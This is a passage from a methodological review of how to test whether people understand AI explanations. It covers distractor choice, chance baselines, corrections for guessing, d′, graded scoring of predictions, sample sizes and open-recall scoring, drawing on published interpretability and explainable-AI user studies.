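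To estimate the most that the explanations could help, Borowski and colleagues chose one photograph from those with the highest activations and one from those with the lowest, which made the distractor about as different from the right answer as it could be. The comparison between natural and synthetic images is fair because the same people did the same easy task with both. But 92% is an upper limit, and it doesn't mean that people understood 92% of what the unit does.

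Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task to nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With the most extreme photographs, people scored about 80% for every network when the reference images were natural. The newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old at the time.

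They then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but drew the two test photographs from less extreme activations, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Even at the 99th percentile, scores fell steeply with natural reference images and came close to chance with synthetic ones. Scores with natural images fell further at the 95th percentile and again at the 85th. The researchers did not test synthetic images at these two harder levels because scores with them were already near chance.

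The drop also varied from unit to unit. The units people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder tasks, so a researcher who used the easy task to find a network's most understandable units could pick the wrong ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues consider whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit responded most strongly to dogs' faces and moderately to car wheels, all the reference images would show dogs, but a test photograph from the 95th percentile might show a wheel, and nobody could be expected to see the connection. The researchers argue that a graph of such a unit's activations might have a small separate peak at the top end. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, and concluded that the harder photographs probably trigger the same behaviour as the extreme ones.

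This defence is reasonable but indirect. The graph counts how many images produce each level of activation, whatever the images show, so dogs and wheels could together form one smooth curve. Borowski and colleagues had noted the criticism that extreme examples may miss features that produce, for example, only 70% of a unit's maximum activation. If that happened here, some of the fall occurred because the reference images left out part of the unit's behaviour, and studying them more carefully would not have helped the participants.

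The harder versions made the distractor more like the right answer, but they also made the right answer a weaker example of what the unit responds to. Replacing only the distractor photograph would show how much each change matters.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) questions whether even the easy version tests understanding of the unit. It gives an example from Zimmermann and colleagues' task, in which people also saw reference images that activated the unit weakly. In the example, these weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, so people can reject the photograph of corn and choose the other one, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. The paper describes a control version that replaces the strongly activating images with ones that carry little or no information about the unit. People who rely only on their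 understanding of what activates the unit should score 50% on this version, and anything higher would come from ruling out the distractor.

### Distractors drawn at random

A researcher can draw the wrong options at random instead of choosing how similar they should be. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) did this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They tested whether readers of the text that some language models write before they answer can tell which sentences in it influence later ones.

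The researchers took texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, wrote while solving 15 school maths problems. To test whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later sentence again. They used settings that remove randomness, so only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. A very low rating meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one, and a high rating meant that it had not.

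Each question showed the text up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked as options. Deleting only one of the four would change the target. The other three were drawn at random from the sentences that had no influence on it. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence.

Eighty people answered 50 questions each and were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The best participant scored 48%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because people spent an average of 52 seconds on each question and those who took longer did no better.

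A random distractor can be very tempting, even though Levy and colleagues say they avoided misleading distractors to give people a fair opportunity to succeed. In one problem about counting sheep in three cities, the target sentence calculates the number of sheep in Charleston as 4 times 20. Most people chose the option that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep". Both facts appear elsewhere in the text and in the problem itself, so a reader has no logical way to tell which one would change the next sentence if deleted.

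In another question, the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" and the right answer is the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Most people chose a calculation instead, which was a sensible guess.

These examples support the researchers' main claim, that models use the words in their reasoning differently from how a human reader would expect. They also show that the test is narrow, because the right answer depends on whether the very next sentence changes. Without "Seattle has 20 sheep", the model first writes that it should work out how many sheep Charleston has, but it may well do the same multiplication soon after. A reader who follows the solution perfectly could therefore fail this question.

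#### Scores below chance

People scored 37.8% on the texts from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on those from Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below the 25% expected from guessing, and chance variation among participants would not explain the gap. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so the average of 80 people has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and 20.9% is about five standard errors below 25%.

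People who guess will score about 25%. People who reliably score below that must be using some information that leads them to the wrong options. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right on only 10 of the 25 and wrong on the other 15. In an exam, such a popular wrong option would normally suggest a mistake in the answer key. Here the key comes from an experiment on the model, so the popular answer may reflect a real misunderstanding, but the question still needs to be checked.

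The readers' shared assumptions and the questions themselves both contributed to the low score, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. In three of the four published examples where most people agreed on a wrong answer, they chose a sentence about the same fact or event as the target. This seems to be a common strategy, and it works when the influential sentence is also the closest in meaning to the target. Whether it works on a given question depends on which sentences were randomly drawn as options.

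Only about 25 of the questions used texts from Qwen3, so a few questions could also change the average noticeably. Replacing three that 10% of people got right with three that 60% got right would raise it from 20.9% to about 27%, which is above chance. Levy and colleagues' main statistical comparison of the two models accounts for differences between participants but not between questions. It therefore shows that people did worse on this set of Qwen3 questions than on this set of DeepSeek-R1 questions, but not that Qwen3's reasoning is harder to follow in general.

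Testing new random distractors with the same target sentences would help settle this. If scores stayed below 25% with several different sets, the readers' assumptions would be the more likely cause. Calculating the score of a simple rule, such as always picking the sentence that shares the most words with the target, would also be useful. If people make the same mistakes as the rule, the researcher learns how people choose their answers, which an average score can't show.

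### Rival models that give the same answers

The options can also be entire models. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) asked 120 people to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% accurate on a standard set of images, but participants saw only images that all three gave the same label. Participants could therefore tell the models apart only by their explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image that each had used.

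This design stops people from choosing a model because its answers look better. It also avoids a problem with prediction tests, where people can classify everyday photographs without help from an explanation. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for using the design. HIVE, a 2022 study of visual explanations, used a similar comparison, but its participants chose among rival predictions.

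In the 2023 experiment, half the participants discussed the explanations by text with what they thought was a chatbot, though a human expert wrote the replies. The others read about the explanations for 15 minutes. Everyone took the same test before and after, and the chance level was 33%.

| Explanation | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
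| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

Conversation helped with both methods. The reading group took the same questions twice and barely improved, so practice doesn't explain the gains.

The large difference between LIME and Grad-CAM is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test whether people could use an explanation when it contained useful information, so they selected images for which the better models had more sensible explanations, such as a heatmap covering a cat's head and body but not the background. People could therefore choose correctly by picking the heatmap that best covered the animal, even if they had little idea how the heatmap worked. People shown Grad-CAM did very well from the start, yet rated their understanding at only about 4 out of 7. Outside the experiment, the more accurate model may not have the more sensible heatmap,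 and the same strategy could then lead people to choose the worse model.

In the 2025 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human expert with a real chatbot and added two more kinds of explanation. Participants who talked to this chatbot improved more than those who talked to a standard one or only read. But the 60 participants were split across three groups and four explanation methods, leaving only five people in each combination, so the results for any single method are very uncertain.

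### Finding the odd one out

In an odd-one-out test, the participant sees several items that belong together and one intruder. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2009 to test how well topic models group words into themes. They took the most typical words of a theme, added a word that was rare in that theme but common in another, and asked people to pick out the added word. In a list such as "goal, referee, striker, oven, penalty, league", "oven" is easy to spot. If the model has grouped words with little in common, people can only guess.

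Researchers now use the same idea to study what goes on inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activity inside a model into many features. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or the names of rivers. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test with five pieces of text, four of which activate a feature. A language model, instead of a person, has to pick the one that doesn't, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

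The intruder comes from texts that activate other features. A text that activated nothing might stand out simply because it was dull. The researchers also divided the texts into ten bands by how strongly they activate the feature, and calculated a score for each band. A feature that makes sense only in its strongest examples will score well in the top band and badly in the others. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same weakness in units when they used harder photographs.

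The test measures whether a feature's examples have something in common that an outsider can see, and it doesn't need a written explanation. If nobody can find the intruder, there may be little about the feature to describe. But a high score doesn't show that any particular description is accurate, or that people would learn anything from it.

The intruder has to differ from the other items only in the property being tested. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test built this way for Boltz-1, an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. Each trial showed five short stretches of protein with marks where a feature was active. The position of the marks could have given the intruder away, so the researchers copied a pattern of marks from a genuine example onto it. The number, grouping and position of the marks then no longer helped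 to identify the intruder.

Even so, the feature was active somewhere inside the intruder in 329 of the 5,640 trials (5.8%), so the "wrong" item partly belonged with the others. Most of these trials involved features that are active so often that it is hard to find a stretch of protein where they are inactive. One feature had this problem in 22 of its 24 trials, which made its test nearly useless despite the low overall error rate. The feature failed the researchers' threshold for being interpretable on all 24 trials together, but passed on the two clean ones. Two trials are too few to show that the feature is interpretable, but the case does show that a low score can come from faulty intruders.

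### Adding "cannot tell from this explanation"

Most forced-choice questions have a right answer that the explanation supports, so they can't show whether people also believe things it doesn't support. Suppose the question is "If Dana's existing debt were lower, would her score be higher?" and the options are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell from this explanation". Dana's explanation lists debt as important but leaves out whether it helped or hurt her, so the right answer is "cannot tell". Someone who answers "yes" has read more into the explanation than it contains.

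*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) used questions of this kind with 200 people. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts disease risk. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one of the statements was true, but not the other.

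On the supported statements, accuracy was highest with a chart of how the prediction changes with two features (85% correct), followed by a chart of each feature's overall importance (68%). It was only 53% with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would give a different result, and 50% with the model's full structure. On the unsupported statements, people did best with counterfactual explanations, but even then only 39% correctly said that they could not infer the answer. The charts that people found easiest to read were among those from which they most often drew unsupported conclusions. With the importance chart and the full structure, people who wrongly thought they could answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

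Each participant saw only one unsupported statement per explanation, so some of the differences may come from the statements. One of the statements for the importance chart claimed that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk, but many people know that being overweight is linked to diabetes. Participants may have answered "true" from general knowledge, not because they thought the chart showed it. Researchers who use such questions have to make very clear that the answer must come from the explanation alone.

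The same group later used more questions, in a setting close to Dana's. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) told people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit on six features. They first interviewed nine people to find out where misreadings come from. People rarely noticed when an explanation lacked the information they were looking for. All nine took a steeper curve to mean a more important feature, although the curve shows only how one applicant's score changes with that feature. Seven assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. Mistakes like these make good distractors because they come from people's actual reasoning.

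The main experiment had 316 participants. One group saw the explanation with a short note about what it shows. Two other groups could also ask a chatbot about it. When people asked for something the explanation could not establish, the simpler chatbot said so and explained why. The fuller version, Explanation Navigator, also showed another explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions without the chatbot. The explanation supported an answer to four, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

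| Group | Feature importance: answerable questions | Feature importance: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Simpler chatbot | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who saw feature importance without a chatbot would have scored 67.6% on a test with only answerable questions, but they recognised fewer than three in ten of the questions that the explanation could not answer. People who saw the curves recognised only 16.4%. Guessing among the options "higher", "lower" and "cannot tell" would be right a third of the time, so this result suggests that people were drawn to an unsupported answer. Some of them may have assumed that every question in a test could be answered.

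The chatbots might have raised scores partly by making people readier to pick "cannot tell" whatever the question was, since these people had just heard several times that an explanation couldn't answer their question. Six of the ten questions were unanswerable, so someone who always picked "cannot tell" would score 60% without reading anything. But that person would get every answerable question wrong, and the chatbot groups' scores on those questions went up. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be real. Checking this requires separate scores for the two kinds of question.

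Xuan and colleagues recommend adding unanswerable questions to tests of explanations in general. These would be easy to write for Dana's bank. It could ask staff whether the same two features matter most for every applicant, and whether paying off the debt would be enough to get her approved. Staff who answer "yes" to either question could give a customer bad advice, even if they remember the explanation perfectly.

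## Separating understanding from guessing and prior knowledge

Suppose the bank's staff read the explanations and then score 70% on a test. They got some answers right by luck and others because of what they already knew about lending. To find out how much the explanations helped, a researcher has to decide which score would mean they didn't help at all.

### Three zero points

The simplest baseline is the score expected from guessing. Researchers can calculate it without recruiting anyone, and it lets them test whether people's answers contain any information at all. But a score above chance doesn't show where that information came from. A loan officer who has never seen the model still knows that missed payments count against applicants, and could score above chance using that knowledge alone.

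Another possible zero point is the score from applying a simple rule of thumb, such as "the model approves everyone who has missed no payments". Researchers can use this score to check whether the test requires understanding. If the rule gives the right answer to 80% of the questions, a participant who also scores 80% may know nothing about the model beyond the rule, although the matching score doesn't prove that the participant used it.

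The right baseline for judging whether an explanation helped is people's score without it, because that score already includes luck, prior knowledge and rules of thumb. It can be well above chance. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, people scored about 21 points above chance on the income model before seeing any explanations, and gained another 11 points after seeing LIME explanations.

Uplift is less useful to a bank that only wants to know whether its staff can predict the model. If they score 90% with the explanation and 88% without it, the uplift is only two points, but the staff predict the model well either way.

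### Correcting for guessing

Chance levels differ between formats, so raw scores are hard to compare. The usual correction assumes that a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If *c* is the chance level, the expected score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 55% on four-option questions becomes (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40, and a score of 70% on two-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. By this estimate, both groups knew 40% of the answers.

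The correction for guessing gives too much credit when people can rule out some of the options without the explanation. Suppose each question has three distractors, and common sense about banks rules out two of them. Someone who has never seen the explanation guesses between the remaining two options and scores 50% on average. The formula gives (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.33, so this person gets credit for knowing a third of the answers. A no-explanation group would reveal the problem, because it would also score 50%.

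Corrected scores are also hard to interpret when people have partial knowledge. In the earlier example about Dana, where some participants remembered only one of the two features, the group scored 85% with the easy options and 65% with the hard ones. After correction, these scores become 0.80 and 0.53. The first is the share of people who remembered at least one feature. The second counts each person who remembered one feature as a third of a person who knew the answer, so it isn't the share of any group. The formula also gives negative values for scores below chance, such as those Levy and colleagues found.

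Scoring without a correction for guessing still assumes that people either remember something or don't. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, point out that percent correct is valid only under this assumption, even though it looks free of theory. They were writing about tests in which people judge whether they have seen an item before, but the same problem arises when a participant half remembers an explanation.

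### Allowing for partial knowledge with d′

Discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is based instead on how strongly a person feels that each option is right. It assumes that this feeling varies in strength from one question to the next but is stronger on average for right options than for wrong ones. The difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′. A person who can't tell right options from wrong ones has a d′ of 0.

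With two options, the person picks whichever feels stronger. The difference between the two feelings has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because both feelings vary. The expected score is therefore:

*p* = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below *z*. When d′ is 1, the score is Φ(0.71), or 76%.

When a question asks about a single case, such as whether the model will approve Sam, a person has only one feeling to judge by and must compare it with a cut-off. Someone who favours neither answer puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, so the expected score is *p* = Φ(d′/2). With the same d′ of 1, this gives only 69%.

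For any number of options *M*, the right option has to feel stronger than all *M* − 1 wrong ones. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the probability as:

*p* = ∫ φ(*x* − d′) Φ(*x*)^(*M*−1) d*x*

For each strength *x*, the formula multiplies how often the right option feels that strong, φ(*x* − d′), by the probability that every wrong option feels weaker, then adds up the results over all *x*. The integral has no simple solution, but Green and Dai also give an approximation. For four options it is Φ((d′ − 0.839)/1.255), which gives about 55% correct when d′ is 1. The table shows how a person with a d′ of 1 would score in several formats.

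| Format | Expected score when d′ = 1 | After the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time, two answers | 69% | 0.38 |
| Two options | 76% | 0.52 |
| Three options | 63% | 0.45 |
| Four options | 55% | 0.40 |
| Eight options | 39% | 0.30 |

If the d′ account is right, the guessing correction gives the same ability a much higher score with two options than with eight. The two methods also differ on the two results that the guessing correction scored equally, at 0.40. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) gives a d′ of 0.99 for 55% correct on four options, but only 0.74 for 70% correct on two.

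The better method depends on whether people's knowledge is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. A participant either remembers that the explanation mentioned existing debt or doesn't, which suits the guessing correction. Someone who compares two photographs probably has a stronger or weaker impression of each, which suits d′. A single average score can't show which kind of knowledge participants have.

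#### What d′ assumes

The formula for several options assumes that the feelings follow normal distributions with the same spread, that they vary independently, and that all the wrong options are equally tempting. It also assumes that people don't favour an option because of its position or label. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognise simplified sounds, notes that this can distort d′ and uses a version that allows for it.

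*Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* gives a more general formula for distractors that are not equally tempting. Each wrong option has its own distribution, and a researcher has to estimate all of them. The simpler formula, like the guessing correction, removes the effect of random guessing but cannot remove the effect of what people already knew. The person who rejects two of three distractors by common sense and scores 50% gets a d′ of 0.84, higher than the 0.74 for someone who scores 70% on questions with two options.

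When people judge one case at a time, they may also lean towards one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to separate this bias from the ability to tell cases apart, which is measured by d′. Suppose a loan officer predicts "approve" for 93% of the applicants the model approves and 31% of those it rejects, while a colleague does so for 84% and 16%. On a test with equal numbers of approved and rejected applicants, the loan officer scores 81% and the colleague 84%, but both have a d′ of about 2. The loan officer scores lower only because of a stronger lean towards "approve".

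The separation works only if the assumptions hold, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful. In an example from Brady and colleagues, d′ is lower for Tim than for John even though Tim has the better memory. Both see 1,000 objects and later have to pick them out from among 1,000 new ones. Tim recognises 900 but also claims to have seen 500 of the new objects, while John recognises 800 and wrongly claims 150. Tim's d′ is therefore 1.28 and John's is 1.88. But if Tim became as cautious as John, he would recognise 850 and wrongly claim only 100, which would raise his d′ to 2.32, above John's.

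Brady and colleagues therefore recommend showing two items together and asking which one the person has seen. A researcher could do the same at the bank by showing staff two applicants, one approved and one rejected, and asking which the model approved. This would be a cleaner measure of how well staff can tell approved applicants from rejected ones, but it would be less informative about their decisions at work, where applications arrive one at a time and a tendency to expect approval could do real damage.

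### How the choice of zero changes a conclusion

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's activation. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, placing a square patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, if the unit responded to dogs' heads, they should choose the copy in which the head was still visible.

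The researchers recruited five groups of 50 people online. Four groups saw nine reference images for the unit. Depending on the group, these were synthetic images, natural photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images and had to decide from the two copies alone.

The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, and the other four groups 66–67%. The researchers also scored several simple rules. Two of them were right about 63% of the time: choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, and choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied area, such as plain sky. The table compares the group that saw synthetic images with each zero point.

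| Zero point | Score | Advantage of people with synthetic images | Difference in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% | 17 points | 0.62 |
| No reference images | 60% | 7 points | 0.26 |
| Best simple rules | 63% | 4 points | 0.15 |

The second row shows that most of the 17 points had nothing to do with the synthetic images. The third shows that a person who ignored the unit and looked for the dog, or avoided the sky, could have done nearly as well. Someone who looked only at the first row could therefore overestimate how well synthetic images let people understand these units.

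The 7-point gap is the right measure of whether the images helped. It was statistically significant, but part of it may have come from the procedure. Groups with reference images had to repeat blocks of four practice questions until they got a whole block right, and the researchers excluded people who needed too many attempts. The researchers couldn't screen the group without reference images this way because its practice questions had no obvious right answer, so that group may have included people who were less careful.

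The 63% for the rules comes from 180 different questions, and another set of images could easily have moved it by three or four points. The researchers also tried four rules, and the best of four tends to look slightly more accurate than it is. On the other hand, applying the main-object rule meant judging what the main object was, and in 58 questions this was so unclear that the researchers replaced the answer with a coin toss. On the other 122, the rule must have been right about 69% of the time.

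People probably didn't follow either of these rules consistently, or the group without reference images would have scored more than 60%. Zimmermann and colleagues compared people's answers with three of the rules, question by question. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance just as the guessing correction does for scores. People's answers agreed most with the rule that chose the copy whose patch hid the less eye-catching area. This was true with or without reference images, which suggests that some people relied on what stood out in the photograph.

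Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1–6 points higher than the online participants. They knew what the task required, so either the images contained little useful information or people couldn't extract it.

### Measuring intuition before the explanation

A no-explanation group shows what people know on average, but not whether the people who received the explanation already knew more. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) therefore tested everyone's intuition first.

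Before learning anything about the model, participants read descriptions of ten people and predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They then studied ten altered versions of these cases, with the model's predictions and explanations, and after each one predicted the model's output for a further variation. One group received all the explanations at once in a report. The other chose questions from a list, such as "What happens if the value of Age is changed?", and received the answers in a chat window. Finally, everyone returned to the original ten cases and predicted the model's output for each.

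The two groups had similar intuition scores at the start, but the chat group, which chose its own questions, did significantly better at the end. Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen person from the chat group would have a higher final score than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. For the intuition scores, the figure was within two percentage points of 50%.

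This is good evidence that the groups' starting knowledge doesn't explain the result. But it doesn't show how much anyone learned, because the researchers scored the first test against people's true incomes and the last against the model's predictions. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a low income for a well-paid plumber. A participant who answers "high" both times is right in the first test and wrong in the last. The researchers also adjusted each test separately for the difficulty of its questions, so the scores are on different scales and subtracting one from the other would make little sense.

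Testing people's intuition against true incomes is useful because it measures how well they can solve the task themselves, a skill they might use instead of predicting the model. Also asking them to guess the model's output would have given a starting score on the same scale as the final one.

The experiment also had no group that saw the model's predictions without explanations, so it can show that the chat worked better than the report, but not that either worked better than no explanation.

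A bigger worry is that Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of their 200 participants. They had added a meaningless feature called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always listed as the least important, and they removed people who used it to justify their final answers. They intended this as an attention check, but people who still thought the feature mattered had not learned what the explanations showed, so the check also removed people whom the explanations hadn't helped.

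### Giving credit for near misses

People are less likely to guess correctly by chance when an AI has more possible outputs, but right-or-wrong scoring still treats all wrong predictions alike. If an AI can move to any of 36 squares on a board, someone who predicts its second choice scores zero, the same as someone who predicts its worst. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) proposes grading wrong predictions by how much worse the predicted move is by the AI's own evaluation.

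Their measure, Loss in Value, works when the AI assigns a value to every possible action:

Loss in Value = value of the AI's chosen action − value of the predicted action

A perfect prediction has a loss of 0. In the researchers' game, a version of noughts and crosses on a nine-by-four board, a move's value was the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. On one turn, the AI's best move was worth 0.2118 and its second-best 0.2009, so predicting the second-best gave a loss of 0.0109. On another turn, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same mistake gave a loss of 0.0427, about four times as much.

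The method also works for a model that gives each class a probability. If the bank's model gave approval for Sam a probability of 52%, the penalty for predicting "reject" would be 0.04. If the probability were 95%, the penalty would be 0.90.

Koujalgi and colleagues tested 86 people in eight groups, each given a different combination of three explanations or none. Each person predicted four of the AI's moves. Only 10 people got the first one right, 3 the second and 3 the third, but 80 got the fourth, where the AI had a winning move. With scores so close to the bottom or top of the scale, right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant difference between the groups. Scoring by how far down the AI's ranking the predicted move was did show a significant difference on the first prediction, where people with a particular pair of explanations did worse than the others (p = 0.042).

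That is a small improvement, and a single result so close to the usual threshold could be due to chance. The researchers say it is unclear whether the new measures are good enough. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which an AI chose among four targets, and again found no significant differences between explanations. Some scores are close together because people really do agree, and changing the scale cannot separate them. On the second prediction in the board game, for example, 62% of people chose the same wrong square.

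Loss in Value needs a comparison group as much as accuracy does. The AI is built to play well, so a good player can predict good moves and have a low loss without knowing anything about the AI. People who saw no explanation had an average loss of 0.056. Of the seven groups that saw explanations, only two did better, at 0.053 and 0.054, and the other five did worse.

*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the explanations for a similar game, using 69 people and 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on only one prediction, while Loss in Value scoring showed differences on six. Participants' comments helped explain these differences. The new version listed the AI's top five options for its previous move. Choosing from that list worked well when the game continued along the same lines, but when the latest move had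 changed the situation, the list was out of date and people who relied on it made worse predictions.

That discovery would help anyone redesigning the explanation, because the good and bad effects could have cancelled out in an average over all 17 predictions. The count of six to one is less convincing because Hamid and colleagues identified the differences by looking at boxplots, which show the median and spread of the scores. When every answer is either right or wrong, the median is also either right or wrong, so a boxplot can look the same for a group with 10% correct and one with 20%. Comparing the percentages might have revealed more.

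The size of each mistake is also based on the AI's own estimates. If the AI wrongly rates two moves as almost equally good, confusing them counts as a small mistake even when one of them would lose the game.

### How many answers a study needs

Guessing hides part of any improvement. Suppose an explanation raises the share of people who know an answer by 20 points, from 20% to 40%. With two options, half of those who don't know guess correctly, so the score rises by only 10 points, from 60% to 70%. With four options, a quarter guess correctly, and the score rises by 15 points, from 40% to 55%.

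A smaller difference takes more answers to detect. The table shows roughly how many answers each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold, if every answer came from a different person.

| Format | Without explanation | With explanation | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 60% | 70% | 350 |
| Four options | 40% | 55% | 170 |
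| Eight options | 30% | 47.5% | 120 |
| Open question, no lucky guesses | 20% | 40% | 80 |

Moving from two options to four halves the number of answers a study needs if people either know the answer or guess at random. If their knowledge is graded, as d′ assumes, the benefit is smaller. Scores of 60% and 70% on two options correspond to d′ values of 0.36 and 0.74, and people with those values would score about 35% and 47% on four options. Detecting that difference takes about 260 answers per group, compared with 350 for two options. The abstract of *d' and variance of d' for four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC)* also describes four options as only slightly more powerful than two or three when d′ is the same.

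A researcher who can write one good distractor but not three may do better to keep two options and ask more questions.

In most studies, each person answers several questions, which reduces the number of people needed. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 18 answers from each of the 50 people in a group, or 900 per group, enough to detect a gap of 7 points. But researchers usually learn less from 18 answers by one person than from single answers by 18 people, because someone who has misunderstood the explanation may get most of the questions wrong for the same reason.

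### What an average can hide

An average of 55% on two-option questions could mean that everyone knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest. It could also mean that 10 people in every 100 understand the model perfectly, while the other 90 understand nothing and score 50% on average by guessing. The correction for guessing gives 0.10 in both cases, so an average near chance doesn't rule out that some people understand the model perfectly.

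Nobody can reliably predict the model in the first case, but ten people can in the second. The bank could have those ten check the model's decisions, or find out what they noticed that the others missed.

A researcher can use individual scores to tell the two cases apart if the test is long enough. With four questions, about six of the 90 guessers would get everything right by luck, and the researcher couldn't separate them from the ten who understood. With 40 questions, a guesser has about a one in 900 chance of getting 30 or more right, so the ten perfect scores would stand out. Baer and colleagues found scores in two clusters, but in the experiment by Levy and colleagues nobody scored above 48%, so the low average did not include anyone who understood fully.

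Averages over questions can mislead in the same way. In the 2021 experiment, people did little better than chance on most units, very well on a few, and clearly worse than chance on one. Hardly any units were close to the overall average of 67%. To learn which units people can understand, a researcher has to ask enough questions about each one.

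## Asking people to recall or describe the explanation

A researcher can also leave out the answer options and have people answer in their own words. The scorer then has to decide how much credit each answer deserves, and that decision can change the score as much as the choice of wrong options can.

### Three kinds of open question

After taking Dana's explanation off the screen, the researcher could ask any of these:

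- Free recall: "Write down everything you remember of the explanation."
- Cued recall: "Here are the six features on the form. Which of them did the explanation name?"
- Rule description: "In your own words, how does the model decide whom to reject?"

Unlike free recall, cued recall gives people a list of feature names, so they only have to remember which ones the explanation highlighted. A researcher who wants to use both should ask for free recall first, because the list reveals the names.

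The third question tests more than memory because Dana's explanation covers only one decision. A participant who writes "it rejects people who miss payments" is inferring how the model works. To score that answer, the researcher has to know the model's real rule, which is rarely possible with a large neural network. Baer and colleagues knew the rule because they had simulated the AI, but they warn that an answer that briefly mentions "peaks" could be scored as correct without showing full understanding.

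### Guessing without options

People can still guess when there are no answer options. Someone who has seen the loan form can write down two of the six feature names at random. Of the 15 possible pairs, one contains both correct features and eight contain one, so the guesser names (1 × 2 + 8 × 1)/15 = 0.67 correct features on average. With half a mark for each correct feature, the average score is 33%, higher than the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option question.

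People who know something about lending will do better still. A group that saw no explanation can't recall one, but the researcher can ask both groups which two features they think counted most.

The scoring also has to penalise wrong answers. Otherwise a participant who lists all six features gets full marks. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, counted the features that people wrongly ticked and those they wrongly left out, and divided the total by the number of features. For Dana's explanation, this measure would give:

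| Features ticked | Omissions | False additions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Missed payments, income | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Missed payments, existing debt, income, savings | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| All six | 0 | 4 | 0.67 |

Tossing a coin for each feature gives an expected error of 0.50, so a blank list scores better than guessing. The first three participants get the same score, although one remembers nothing and another remembers both features but wrongly adds two others. Reporting omissions and false additions separately avoids this problem.

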